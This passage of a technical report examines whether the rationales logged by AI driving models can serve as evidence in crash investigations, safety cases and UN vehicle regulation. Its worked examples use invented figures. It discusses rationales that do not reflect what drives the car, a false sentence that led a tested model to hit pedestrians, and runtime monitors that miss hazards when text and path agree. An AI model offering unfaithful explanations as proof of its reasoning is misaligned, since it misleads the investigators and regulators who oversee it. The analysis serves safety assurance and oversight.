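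The update also tested the explanation. If the software's tendency to clear the way had been the only cause, the incidents should have stopped, but they continued. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA also wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

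The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and nearly a year has passed since. In an invented example, with 20 incidents in the first two months and 22 over the next nine school months, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about 2.4. The real numbers are not public because the filing marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the document.

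Waymo's explanation may also have been right about the autumn incidents but incomplete for the winter ones. The January car may have passed the bus because a person gave a wrong answer, which no change to the software's priorities would have prevented. NHTSA has closed its original evaluation in favour of the query. As of mid-November, the NTSB had not yet published a probable cause.

### A worked example: the video and the sentence disagree

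Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues argued for logging reasons before models like Alpamayo existed. In *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (2021), they imagined a collision between two cars turning left at a junction without signals. If the automated car had stored an explanation with each action, they argued, investigators could work out which car had made the wrong decision. They did not test whether such explanations are faithful. A hypothetical crash shows how much investigators would still have to do with an explanation in the log.

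A Level 4 robotaxi travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) hits a pedestrian at night. A shop's security camera shows her stepping off the kerb 2.5 seconds before impact. The impact is hard enough to trigger the EDR, which shows steady speed and no braking. The last logged rationale reads "Keep speed since no road user needs attention."

Investigators should first check whether braking would have helped. When she stepped out, the car was

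13.4 × 2.5 = 33.5 metres away.

With hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed

13.4² / (2 × 7) ≈ 12.8 metres to stop,

a distance it would cover in just under a second at full speed. The system therefore had about 1.5 seconds in which to react. At ten plans a second that is 15 plans, and investigators should read the rationales for all 15. The last one may be a copy of a sentence that the model wrote before she left the kerb.

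At least five explanations fit the evidence:

| Explanation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Not in the images | The security camera filmed her, but the images that reached the model did not show her |
| Missed | She was in the model's images, but the model did not register her |
| Misjudged | The model registered her but planned as if she would stay out of the way |
| Wrong text | The model would have braked on the images alone, but its false sentence kept the car at speed |
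| Plan not carried out | The model planned to brake in spite of its sentence, and the car did not follow the plan |

"No road user needs attention" could mean that nobody was there or that somebody was there who didn't matter, so it fits a missed pedestrian and a misjudged one equally well. It counts somewhat against the possibility that the model planned to brake but the car failed to do so, because a model about to brake would seldom write it.

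Four tests cover all ten pairs:

| To separate | Test | Result that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan not carried out, from the other four | Read the logged trajectories | They slow down only if the car failed to follow the plan |
| Not in the images, from missed, misjudged and wrong text | Look at the stored images at the size the model received | She is absent or unrecognisable only if the images were at fault |
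| Wrong text, from missed and misjudged | Delete the sentence and replay many times | The model brakes only if the text was holding it back |
| Missed, from misjudged | Erase the pedestrian and replay many times | The output changes only if the model had registered her |

A person who is obvious in the security video may be tiny in the model's input. If a camera covers 120 degrees across 576 pixels, each pixel spans about a fifth of a degree, so a person half a metre wide at 33.5 metres is about four pixels wide. A second camera with a narrower view might show the person far better, so investigators need the images from every camera.

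To test whether a model's stated reason caused a crash, engineers should delete that reason from the replay rather than replace it with a true sentence. As in Uber's simulations, a sentence such as "Slow down for the pedestrian" might make a model brake even if it had never registered the pedestrian, and the replay would wrongly suggest that the original reason had caused the crash.

Erasing the pedestrian from the images can also mislead. If the output changes, the model had detected her, but if it stays the same, the model may have missed her or may have detected her without this affecting the output. In that case, engineers could edit the images to move her to the middle of the lane. If the model had only misjudged her path, it should now brake. If it still drives on, it probably cannot detect her, although a clumsy edit could have the same effect.

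Suppose the logged paths keep a steady speed and the narrower camera shows the pedestrian clearly. In 400 replays with different seeds, the model brakes 6 times. It brakes 8 times with the sentence deleted, 5 times with the pedestrian erased, and only 11 times with her moved into the lane. Investigators could conclude that the model had probably missed her and that the sentence had little effect on whether it braked. The sentence would then fairly reflect what the model had registered, even though it misdescribed the street.

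The NTSB could name the failure to detect the pedestrian as the probable cause and recommend changes to the developer's night-time testing. NHTSA would want to know how often the same model fails to detect people in the dark, which would require data from many cars.

More than one explanation may be correct. If deleting the sentence had raised the number of runs in which the model braked from 6 to 150, the text would have contributed, but the model would still have driven on in most runs. The report should then name both the weak detection and the misleading text.

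If the company stored the rationales and trajectories but not the images, investigators could establish whether the car had followed its plan, though they could not distinguish among the other four explanations. The NTSB could still report the sentence as the system's output, but it would have no basis for naming any of the four as the cause.

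## Stated reasons in a safety case under UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

An investigator needs the reason for one manoeuvre, but a developer writing a safety case has to support a claim about future drives and may want to offer many thousands of logged rationales as evidence.

### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts that people can trust, and an argument explains why those facts support the claim.

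Suppose a company claims that its robotaxi detects pedestrians at night. Its evidence is a test in which the system detected the pedestrian in 4,900 of 5,000 night-time recordings. The argument is that the recordings resemble the streets where the car will drive, so the detection rate should be similar there. The context states the conditions that the claim covers, such as the city, the top speed and the software version. A defeater is a reason the claim may be false even though the evidence is accurate. For example, if all 5,000 recordings come from dry nights, the claim may be false in the rain.

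Developers often draw the whole structure in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle holds a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how the developer has split a goal into smaller ones. A circle stands for a solution, meaning an item of evidence, which may be a test report of several hundred pages. A box with rounded ends holds context. Arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it, so an assessor can start at the top and ask at every arrow why the lower shape supports the upper one. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) uses "safety case" to mean the diagram together with all the documents behind it.

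They also keep the argument that the developer has reduced the risk separate from the argument for trusting that reasoning. GSN uses "assurance claim points" to mark where the second argument is needed. In the pedestrian example, a mark on the arrow to the test result would point to the developer's argument that the recordings are representative.

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, criticise the habit of writing the safety argument at the end of development around whatever evidence is at hand. They note that this bias has already led to severe incidents, for instance in aviation. The temptation is strong for developers of driving models that constantly generate rationales, because they have a huge supply of easily collected material. A developer who writes the claim first has to work out what would support it before looking at the logs.

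### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), so it doesn't apply to Level 2 systems such as the Mercedes one. The third edition added self-driving trucks like Einride's. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a safety case based on claims and included long lists of prompts for the developer to consider. Loba, Salem and colleagues point out that the standard gives criteria for judging a safety case but no procedure for constructing one. A developer may therefore offer rationales as evidence, and an assessor may find them inadequate.

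Underwriters Laboratories (2020) lists the topics UL 4600 covers, including risk analysis, testing, tool qualification, validation of the autonomous functions, data integrity and human-machine interaction. The list has no entry for vehicle-generated explanations, but several entries would affect them. Data integrity matters if the developer relies on logged explanations. Tool qualification matters if an AI judge compares the explanations with the planned paths, because the judge's errors become errors in the evidence.

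For vehicles in service, UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the developer has to reconsider the claim. An indicator might be the number of times per 10,000 crossings that a car fails to yield to a pedestrian. A count of rationales that mention pedestrians would be a poor indicator, since it could change when the developer retrains the model to word its rationales differently, even if the driving stays the same.

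### ISO/PAS 8800 and its neighbours

ISO divides road-vehicle safety among several documents. A robotaxi with a driving model could come under all of them:

| Document | What it covers | Example at the crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A memory error corrupts the camera image |
| ISO 21448 | Functions that fall short without any fault | The camera works as designed but shows too little at night |
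| ISO/PAS 8800 | Both kinds of risk in parts that use AI | The model learned from too few pedestrians in the dark |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Automated driving systems as a whole | The company argues that the complete robotaxi is safe |

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It also draws on two annexes about machine learning, Annex D.2 of ISO 21448 and Annex B of ISO/TS 5083, which Simkin (2023) lists in *AI and Functional Safety*. Annex B in turn applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. The analysis of what could go wrong on the road remains part of the vehicle-level standards.

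ISO explains that AI is too varied, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on every product. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore focuses on the principles of an assurance argument, and each project writes its own. It isn't specific to any type of AI model, so it neither requires nor prohibits stated reasons.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example with a component that recognises stop signs. The vehicle-level analysis leads to a requirement that the component detect a stop sign in 95 percent of the camera frames where one is within 80 metres on the car's planned path. Engineers turn this and two related requirements into one target, a test score of at least 0.90. They collect training images, remove road signs not used on British roads, and add artificial rain and fog where real examples are scarce. People who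 took no part in development then assemble separate data for the final test.

A VLA model breaks this chain at the first link because it has no list of detected objects to score. Scoring the objects mentioned in its rationale instead would be misleading. In Uber's simulations, Alpamayo 1.5's text often left out distant red lights, many of which the model may have registered anyway. The developer needs a separate test of what the model's driving depends on.

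The training data requirements may be the part of ISO/PAS 8800 that applies most directly to rationales. Developers must look for weaknesses in their datasets that could lead to unsafe behaviour, and define countermeasures. NVIDIA's 700,000 example rationales are training data, and people verified only about a tenth of them. If the planner uses the text, a developer would have to explain why errors in the unverified rationales don't matter. ISO/PAS 8800 also has a chapter on confidence in software development tools, which seems to cover automated labellers. But according to ISO's scope statement, the document gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI.

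After launch, the developer has to collect field data, reassess the assurance argument periodically, and approve a retrained model again before release. Evidence about an old version's stated reasons may not apply to the retrained one. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 share an architecture, yet the same kinds of sentence edits change their paths differently.

The material in ISO/PAS 8800 closest to explanation is in an annex that gives guidance rather than requirements. In ISO's draft of August 2024, that annex has headings for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an output, and for "interpretable latent features", which are internal values that people can read. Both would help engineers look inside a model, and MIT's CW-Net is closer to them than a free-form sentence is. Neither the draft's contents list nor the published one has a heading for text that a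 car generates. A separate specification, TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers explainability in AI generally, and its intended users include auditors who judge whether an explanation is sufficient.

Newer versions are on the way, though ANSI's web store still listed the 2023 edition of UL 4600 as the most recent in June 2026. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and dropped a plan to replace it with two more provisional documents. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is the start of a full International Standard with general requirements. The German standards body DIN lists two further projects that began in June, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Committees could still add guidance on driving models that generate text.

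### Whose rationale the standards mean

Safety standards often use the word "rationale", generally for a developer's reason for a decision. Hawkins, for example, tells developers to keep a log of their design decisions "and their rationale". An entry might explain why the team chose a particular type of object detector, and nothing in the log comes from the car.

Atakishiyev and colleagues, whose 2021 paper argued for logging a car's reasons, read ISO 26262 differently. They wrote that it requires a self-driving car to provide "intelligible and evidence-based rationales" for the safety of its decisions, and added that the vehicle should report the residual risk of particular actions. They cited the 2011 edition as a whole, without naming a clause.

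The terms of ISO 26262 don't support that reading. The standard defines a safety case as an argument that functional safety has been achieved, with evidence from the documents that development produces. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has added safety measures, so it applies to a design, not to a single turn or stop. Loba, Salem and colleagues cite a passage in Part 10 that describes two ways to argue for safety, from the product's features and from the process that produced it. In both, the developer makes the argument, a duty that Atakishiyev and colleagues seem to have transferred to the car.

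ISO 26262 doesn't require cars to generate text, so logging a sentence for every manoeuvre doesn't meet any part of the standard.

### RAISE, a method for models that take instructions

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose RAISE, a safety case method for driving models that accept instructions in ordinary language, in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*. They tried it on SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator. For example, the safety case has to show that the car would refuse if a passenger told it to reverse while somebody was standing behind it.

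The method starts with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the standard procedure for working out how a vehicle function could cause harm. The team listed five functions of SimLingo: processing camera information, reaching the destination, commenting on the driving situation, aligning its actions, and rejecting dangerous instructions. They combined the ways each function could fail with nine driving situations, such as crossing an intersection, changing lanes and reversing. For each combination they rated how severe the harm would be, how likely it was and how well people could control it. They then set a safety goal for each top-priority hazard.

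An ordinary hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) covers only what can go wrong. RAISE adds "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction. Without them, a car that refused every instruction would appear safe even though it would never reach its destination.

The results go into two reusable GSN diagrams with blanks for the details of a particular system. The developer uses the Reject Instruction pattern to argue that the car refuses dangerous instructions, and the Accept Adequate Instructions pattern to argue that it accepts safe ones, taking one driving situation at a time. An algorithm fills in the blanks, splits the goals further and looks for evidence to support each lowest-level goal. The top goal in SimLingo's safety case is that the model is sufficiently safe to use, in a context that includes the simulator, the single type of sensor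 and other road users who behave randomly.

SimLingo's commentary is one of the five functions, but the team's detailed argument doesn't rely on it. The paper works out only the goals on rejecting and accepting instructions, and an assessor can check both by watching what the car does. The team leaves explainability to future work, though the paper's background section says that explanations increase passengers' "sense of safety", which is a claim about how passengers feel.

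RAISE is a method for structuring an argument, and the case study shows that it can produce one for a real model. The case study doesn't show that SimLingo refuses dangerous instructions reliably. Handling the reversing example also takes more than language skills, because a car with only a forward camera can't see who is behind it.

RAISE covers text given to a model, but a model's own rationale can affect its planner in much the same way. When Uber's researchers gave Alpamayo 1.5 a false statement that the road was clear, the car hit pedestrians it had previously stopped for. A developer could reuse the Reject Instruction pattern for that hazard, replacing the passenger's instruction with the model's own false statement.

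### Four possible uses

Rationales could enter a safety case in at least four places:

| Use | Claim | Main defeater | Test that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in development | Reading the text helps engineers find faults that other tests miss | Some faults leave no trace in the text | Plant known faults, then compare teams with and without the text |
| Showing that behaviour rests on the right cue | The car slows for pedestrians, not for painted stripes | The model might write the same sentence whatever made it slow | Erase the pedestrian or the stripes and replay |
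| Triggering a fallback while driving | Switching to a backup when text and path disagree prevents crashes | One error can affect both the text and the path | Test with hazards that the model misses, and count false alarms in ordinary driving |
| Sorting incidents in the field | Searching the text finds the events that need review | A model that missed a hazard writes an ordinary sentence | Compare the search with incidents found by other means |

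Finding faults is the use of stated reasons with the best support so far, because every unreliable rationale or mismatched path in DriveAlignBench gives engineers something to investigate. To test whether engineers find more faults with the rationales, a developer could plant 40 faults in copies of the software, such as a blurred side camera or mislabelled signs, and give the rationales to only half the engineers.

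The stakes are also lower here, because a misleading sentence may waste weeks of a team's time but won't make the car less safe if the team checks every repair by testing how the car drives. In the terms of Loba, Salem and colleagues, the text supports an argument about the development process. A search of the text that finds no faults adds very little, because some faults never show up there.

A model that had learned to slow for crosswalk stripes would pass every test at marked crossings and could fail the first time somebody crossed elsewhere. Hawkins lists a relevant requirement, that testing give confidence that the AI system has no unintended properties. A rationale that names the pedestrian is almost no evidence that the model is responding to the pedestrian. Manalu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 could change its stated reason while its path stayed roughly the same, so the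 evidence has to come from edited scenes.

A monitor could compare the model's stated reasons with the car's path during driving and switch to a simpler backup system when they disagree. The lane-aware monitor with the strongest judge caught 7 of 9 unsafe paths but also flagged 18 of 91 safe ones. With only 9 unsafe paths, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 97 percent.

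False alarms would be crippling on the road. At ten plans a second, a car makes 36,000 plans an hour, and if the monitor flagged safe plans at the same rate it would raise

36,000 × 18/91 ≈ 7,100

false alarms in that hour, or about two a second. The benchmark scenes were harder than ordinary driving, so the true figure should be lower. But even one false alarm in 1,000 plans would mean 36 an hour. A fallback that brakes isn't harmless either, as Hawkins notes that cars which stop without cause increase the potential for rear-end collisions.

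A monitor that compares the model's stated reason with its planned path may miss the most important hazard. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, it may write "keep speed since no road user needs attention" and plan to keep its speed. The monitor raises no alarm because the text and the path agree. The developer would need to test the monitor on a large set of such cases. Catching 29 unsafe paths out of 29 supports a claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the monitor catches at least 90 percent, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. A claim of 99 percent requires 299 out of 299. Checking the text against radar would be more independent than checking it against the same model's path.

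**Sorting incidents.** Text is easy to search, and a fleet produces far more video than anyone can watch. The search will find the events that the model noticed. To estimate how many it misses, a company can compare it with another source, such as hard braking, passenger complaints and reports from remote staff. Suppose the text search finds 120 near misses in a month, the other sources find 50, and 30 appear in both. The search found 30 of the 50 that the other sources turned up, or 60 percent, so the estimated total is

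120 × 50 / 30 = 200.

The figures are invented, and the estimate assumes that the two methods miss events independently, which is probably false. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian won't mention her or brake hard for her, so the real total would be higher than the estimate. The company can use the search to decide what to review first, but it shouldn't put a falling count of text matches into the safety case as proof of falling risk.

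### A worked argument about yielding to pedestrians

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to claim that its system yields to pedestrians because it detects them. A first version of the argument might rely only on the system's stated reasons. The figures in both versions are invented.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal G1 | The system yields to pedestrians because it detects them |
| Context C1 | One city, streets up to 30 mph, software version 4.2 |
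| Strategy S1 | Argue from the reasons the model stated when it yielded |
| Solution Sn1 | In 9,700 of 10,000 logged occasions when the car yielded, the rationale names a pedestrian |

Sn1 can't show that the system yields, because the log contains only occasions when the car yielded. If the car had also driven past 200 people waiting to cross, the figure would still be 97 percent.

A log of a driving model's stated reasons can't show that those reasons caused its actions, since the model might name a pedestrian even when something else slowed the car. Logging ten million occasions instead of ten thousand would not fix this.

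The repaired version splits G1 into goals that can fail separately:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal G1 | The system yields to pedestrians because it detects them |
| Context C1 | As before, plus a definition of yielding: the car lets a person who is on the crossing or stepping onto it pass without having to stop |
| Strategy S1 | Argue separately about how often it yields, what makes it yield, and what its own text can do |
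| Goal G2 | It fails to yield in fewer than 1 in 5,000 crossings |
| Solution Sn2 | 3,000 staged crossings with dummies, by day and night, without a failure |
| Solution Sn3 | 60,000 real crossings in supervised road trials, with 4 failures |
| Goal G3 | Where there is no other reason to stop, the pedestrian makes it yield |
| Solution Sn4 | Replays of 1,000 of those occasions with the pedestrian erased: the car drives on in 930 |
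| Solution Sn5 | The same replays with an irrelevant object erased instead: the car still yields in 992 |
| Goal G4 | A false sentence from the model does not stop it from yielding |
| Solution Sn6 | The same replays with the pedestrian present and the text changed to "Keep speed since the crosswalk is clear", followed by simulated drives with that sentence repeated |

G2 states a maximum failure rate instead of "always" because the road trials included failures. The company takes the acceptable rate from its vehicle-level hazard analysis. With no failures in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so the staged crossings alone show only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. They are useful because they cover rare situations, such as a child in dark clothing. The road trials had four failures in 60,000 crossings, which gives an upper limit of about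 1 in 6,600 and meets the goal. The company must find the road crossings with a separate detector or human reviewers, because searching the model's text would miss any pedestrians the text omits.

For G3, the company must explain the 70 replays in which the car still yielded. Suppose 55 of them show a red light or a stopped car ahead, either of which is reason enough to stop. In the other 15, the car may have yielded because it tends to slow for the stripes, and engineers can test this by erasing the stripes too and running the scenes again. If the cause remains unknown, the company has to record the 15 as known weaknesses and report them to the team responsible for the whole vehicle, as Hawkins describes.

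An assessor can still ask whether Sn4 measures what it seems to. The company would attach an assurance claim point at Sn4, with evidence that the unedited replays reproduce the logged paths, that an independent detector finds no trace of the erased pedestrians, and that people outside the model's training team chose the scenes.

G4 has no counterpart in the first version, and it might be the hardest goal to meet. Alpamayo 1.5 failed the equivalent test in Uber's simulator. Text that the company offered as support for G1 could, in another situation, cause G1 to fail. The company might need a separate emergency braking system that ignores the text. If the planner never receives the text, the design documents can support G4 without replays.

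The rationales are no longer evidence in the repaired version, but engineers can still use them to find scenes to replay, for example among the 300 occasions when the car yielded and its text mentioned no pedestrian.

All the evidence applies to software version 4.2. After an update, the company can repeat the replays fairly quickly, but repeating the 60,000 supervised crossings could take months. The company would have to argue that the old trials still apply to the new model, or release the update to a few cars first and watch whether they fail to yield more often than once in 5,000 crossings.

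## Stated reasons under the UN rules for automated driving

UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary standards, but new UN rules will make a safety case compulsory in many countries and require a public authority to review it. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), where governments negotiate the UN's vehicle rules, adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two instruments, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) and a UN Regulation due to become No. 185, which share most of their technical content.

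### Two treaties and two ways of certifying a car

Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty based on type approval, in which a government authority reviews the manufacturer's documents and test results before the vehicle goes on sale. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the EU, Japan and South Korea among the places that apply such regulations. These places also recognise one another's approvals, so a robotaxi approved in Germany could go on sale in Japan without a second review of its safety case.

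GTR 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether to write the regulation into national law. In the United States, manufacturers self-certify their vehicles, and NHTSA can test the cars afterwards. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a member that cannot adopt a global regulation explains why to WP.29 in writing. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley predicts that the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its own rules, though manufacturers may follow it to have one benchmark across markets.

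Regulation 185 can enter into force no earlier than the end of January 2027. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the members of the 1958 treaty six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force the same day. Press accounts misjudged this timing, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the rules would enter into force in about a month. GTR 26 has no such waiting period, but it binds no manufacturer until a country adopts it.

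Both instruments cover only Levels 3 to 5. Regulation 185 covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking. That would include robotaxis and self-driving trucks like Einride's.

### What a manufacturer has to show

The rules set broad goals, requiring an automated system to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", comply with traffic rules and not cause collisions. According to UNECE, a co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. Assessors will therefore spend much of their time judging arguments, and a manufacturer could use a driving model's stated reasons to support several of those arguments.

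It might do so under the ban on causing collisions. In the crosswalk crash, the company could submit the line about the pedestrian to show that its car had a good reason to brake, though video of her would be better evidence. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, objected that the ban is absolute even though the draft acknowledges that causation is complex.

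The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for controlling safety from development until the cars leave service. Auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically. They could examine how the company handles rationales, although a rationale itself is not evidence that the procedures are good. For example, they could take 20 plans that a monitor had flagged as mismatches and check what an engineer did about each. They could also ask who may change a filter that rewords the rationales.

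The Netherlands has also proposed an AI management system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would cover data, model development, validation, model changes and monitoring. Auditors could then examine the example rationales and rewards used in training. The proposal also aims to avoid renewed approval each time a manufacturer updates its model. That would weaken oversight of rationales, because a company could release an update that changed the text's influence on the path, as Alpamayo 1.5 did, without the authority seeing new replay results.

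The rules combine simulation, track tests and road tests. A manufacturer could submit rationales with the results to argue that its car passed for the right reason. If the car stops in front of a dummy on a test track and its stated reason is a pedestrian, an assessor could ask for the same run without the dummy to see whether the car still stops.

The rules on simulation may matter more for rationales than any other part of the UN rules. According to UNECE's summary, an amendment from June requires manufacturers to document what each simulation toolchain covers and its limits. A replay with edited images is a kind of simulation, so an assessor could reasonably ask for the same documents about the replay software.

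The Alliance complains that the draft's simulation rules cover even the qualifications of individual staff. If assessors apply those rules to replays but accept rationales without testing them, a company will find it easier to submit a rationale than to check it. Assessors can remove the incentive to submit untested rationales by giving them no weight as evidence of cause.

The safety case goes to the approval authority under Regulation 185, or to whichever assessor a country designates under GTR 26. The manufacturer has to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. It could include rationales in the safety case in any of the ways that UL 4600 leaves open, and the assessor could ask which claim each set of rationales supports and whether that claim would still hold if the rationales were wrong. The June amendment also covers how the manufacturer describes the system's response to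 failures. A monitor that switches to a backup when a rationale and the vehicle's path disagree would belong in that description, along with its rate of false alarms.

Assessors may not have a fixed procedure for such questions. The United Kingdom pointed out in September that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision on how to assess them. One authority might then accept rationales that another would reject, and under mutual recognition the more lenient decision would also apply abroad. Switzerland had asked in January whether the rules on an authority's expertise also apply to authorities that receive a foreign approval. According to UNECE, the British representative replied that they apply only to authorities that grant approvals.

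Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer has to monitor them and report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, including some injuries and some crashes that leave a car needing a tow. The manufacturer could quote a model's rationale in these reports. It might also propose an indicator based on the rationales, such as the share of plans whose rationale does not match the path.

Measured distances are the baseline that indicator should outperform. The European Commission tested indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a US dataset of recorded driving. It scored them by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision had an AUC of 0.832. A manufacturer could calculate the AUC of its text indicator on its own fleet's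 crashes and compare it with the AUCs of the distance measures on the same data.

### Duties to explain

NHTSA's outline of the draft and the law firms' accounts mention no duty on a system to explain its manoeuvres. They mention no ban on submitting such explanations either. These are short summaries of long documents, so they can't exclude a narrower clause in an annex. The provisions that come closest concern other things:

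- **Recorded data.** Sidley reports that manufacturers must supply information for interpreting what the DSSAD recorder stores. This explains what the data mean, not why the car acted as it did.
- **Safety claims.** Canada submitted a paper in November 2025 on verifying the "traceability of safety claims", which GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists. The title refers to claims that a manufacturer makes, and a claim can be traceable to its evidence even if nobody can trace a single braking decision.
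- **Handing back control.** Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed in September 2026 that a car which breaks off a handover to the driver should promptly tell the driver why. This would be a real duty to state a reason, but only about who is driving.

The draft also describes itself as "technology neutral", which helps explain why it doesn't single out systems that generate text. The same broad requirements apply to a modular system with a readable object list and to a single network without one.

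In a paper for a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, Japan listed three concerns about end-to-end driving systems: outsiders can see little of how they decide, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed that the group identify the key issues, then discuss possible requirements specific to such systems, and then amend the rules.

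A rationale seems to answer the first concern, because anyone can read it. It doesn't help with reproducibility, and it helps to find a root cause only if somebody tests it. If the group required a system to make its decisions "visible", a manufacturer might comply by producing fluent sentences that have no effect on the vehicle's path. Requiring manufacturers to archive each model version and replay any reported occurrence at the authority's request would address the other two concerns directly, and it would let the authority test the rationales.

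Changes will take time, since the group's plan for this second phase runs from 2026 to 2028 and its first session is due in The Hague in December. A separate guidance document may come sooner. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that WP.29 could adopt it in March 2027. According to UNECE, the draft covers safety cases and the credibility of simulation but creates no new obligations. It could still specify what assessors should ask for when a manufacturer submits a system's stated reasons.

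### A worked example: sudden stops at tunnel exits

Suppose a carmaker's robotaxis are type-approved in one country and operate in another. In three months they leave road tunnels 60,000 times. In 24 of these cases, the car stops abruptly just after the exit and the vehicle behind hits it. The figures are invented.

The carmaker reports the crashes with the rationales from its logs. In 20 of the 24 cases, the model wrote "Stop for the stationary vehicle ahead." The video shows no vehicle, only low sun reflected on a wet road. The carmaker concludes that its model mistook reflections for vehicles, and it proposes to retrain the model on more images of wet roads.

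The false sentence has already helped engineers by giving them something specific to look for. Before the authority accepts it as the explanation, it needs to know how often the sentence appears when nothing goes wrong. Occurrence reports cover only events serious enough to report, so they leave out the trips on which the model wrote the same sentence and drove on. Suppose the full logs contain the sentence on 1,200 of the 59,976 other trips, or 2 percent. The sentence is then about 42 times as common in the crashes as elsewhere (83 percent against 2 percent). But the car stopped abruptly and was hit on only 20 of the 1,220 trips with the sentence, so the sentence alone can't account for the crashes.

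The authority also needs the images and the model version for a replay. Negotiators worked on the image requirement until shortly before the vote. A proposal from May 2026, summarised by UNECE, set the recording period for images at seven seconds before and after an event. That would cover the whole of each stop, though compression of the images could still distort a replay. Suppose engineers replay all 24 cases:

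| Replay | Cases in which the car stops |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 22 of 24 |
| Tunnel sign erased, as a control | 22 of those 22 |
| Sentence deleted | 21 of those 22 |
| Reflection erased | 7 of those 22 |

Erasing the reflection prevents the stop in 15 of the 24 crashes, so the carmaker's explanation holds for those 15, not for the 20 that the text suggests. In seven others, the car still stops, perhaps because of the sudden change in brightness at the exit. The replay can't reproduce the remaining two. Deleting the sentence prevents only one stop, so retraining the model to write better sentences would not solve the problem.

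As with any outside replay, the authority should control the edits and confirm the model version. That may be difficult if another company supplied the model. The United Kingdom and its approval agency have considered letting a supplier get separate approval for a driving system that several carmakers could then use. Their paper lists unclear legal responsibility and the possibility that companies withhold information among the drawbacks. A carmaker using such a system might have the logged sentences but no right to run the model. The authority where the crashes happened would probably also need help from the one that granted the approval, because its staff reviewed the safety case.

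Then the authority has to check the remedy. The cars crashed on 4 of every 10,000 trips. If the retraining cured only the reflections, 9 of the 24 crashes would remain, a rate of 1.5 in 10,000. By the 3/n rule used for the staged crossings, the cars would need

3 / 0.00015 = 20,000

trips without such a crash to show that the retraining had done more than that. At the earlier pace this would take a month, but a month of dry weather or high sun would show very little. Waymo's school-bus incidents, which continued after its recall, are a reason to insist on the check.

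### How national regimes compare

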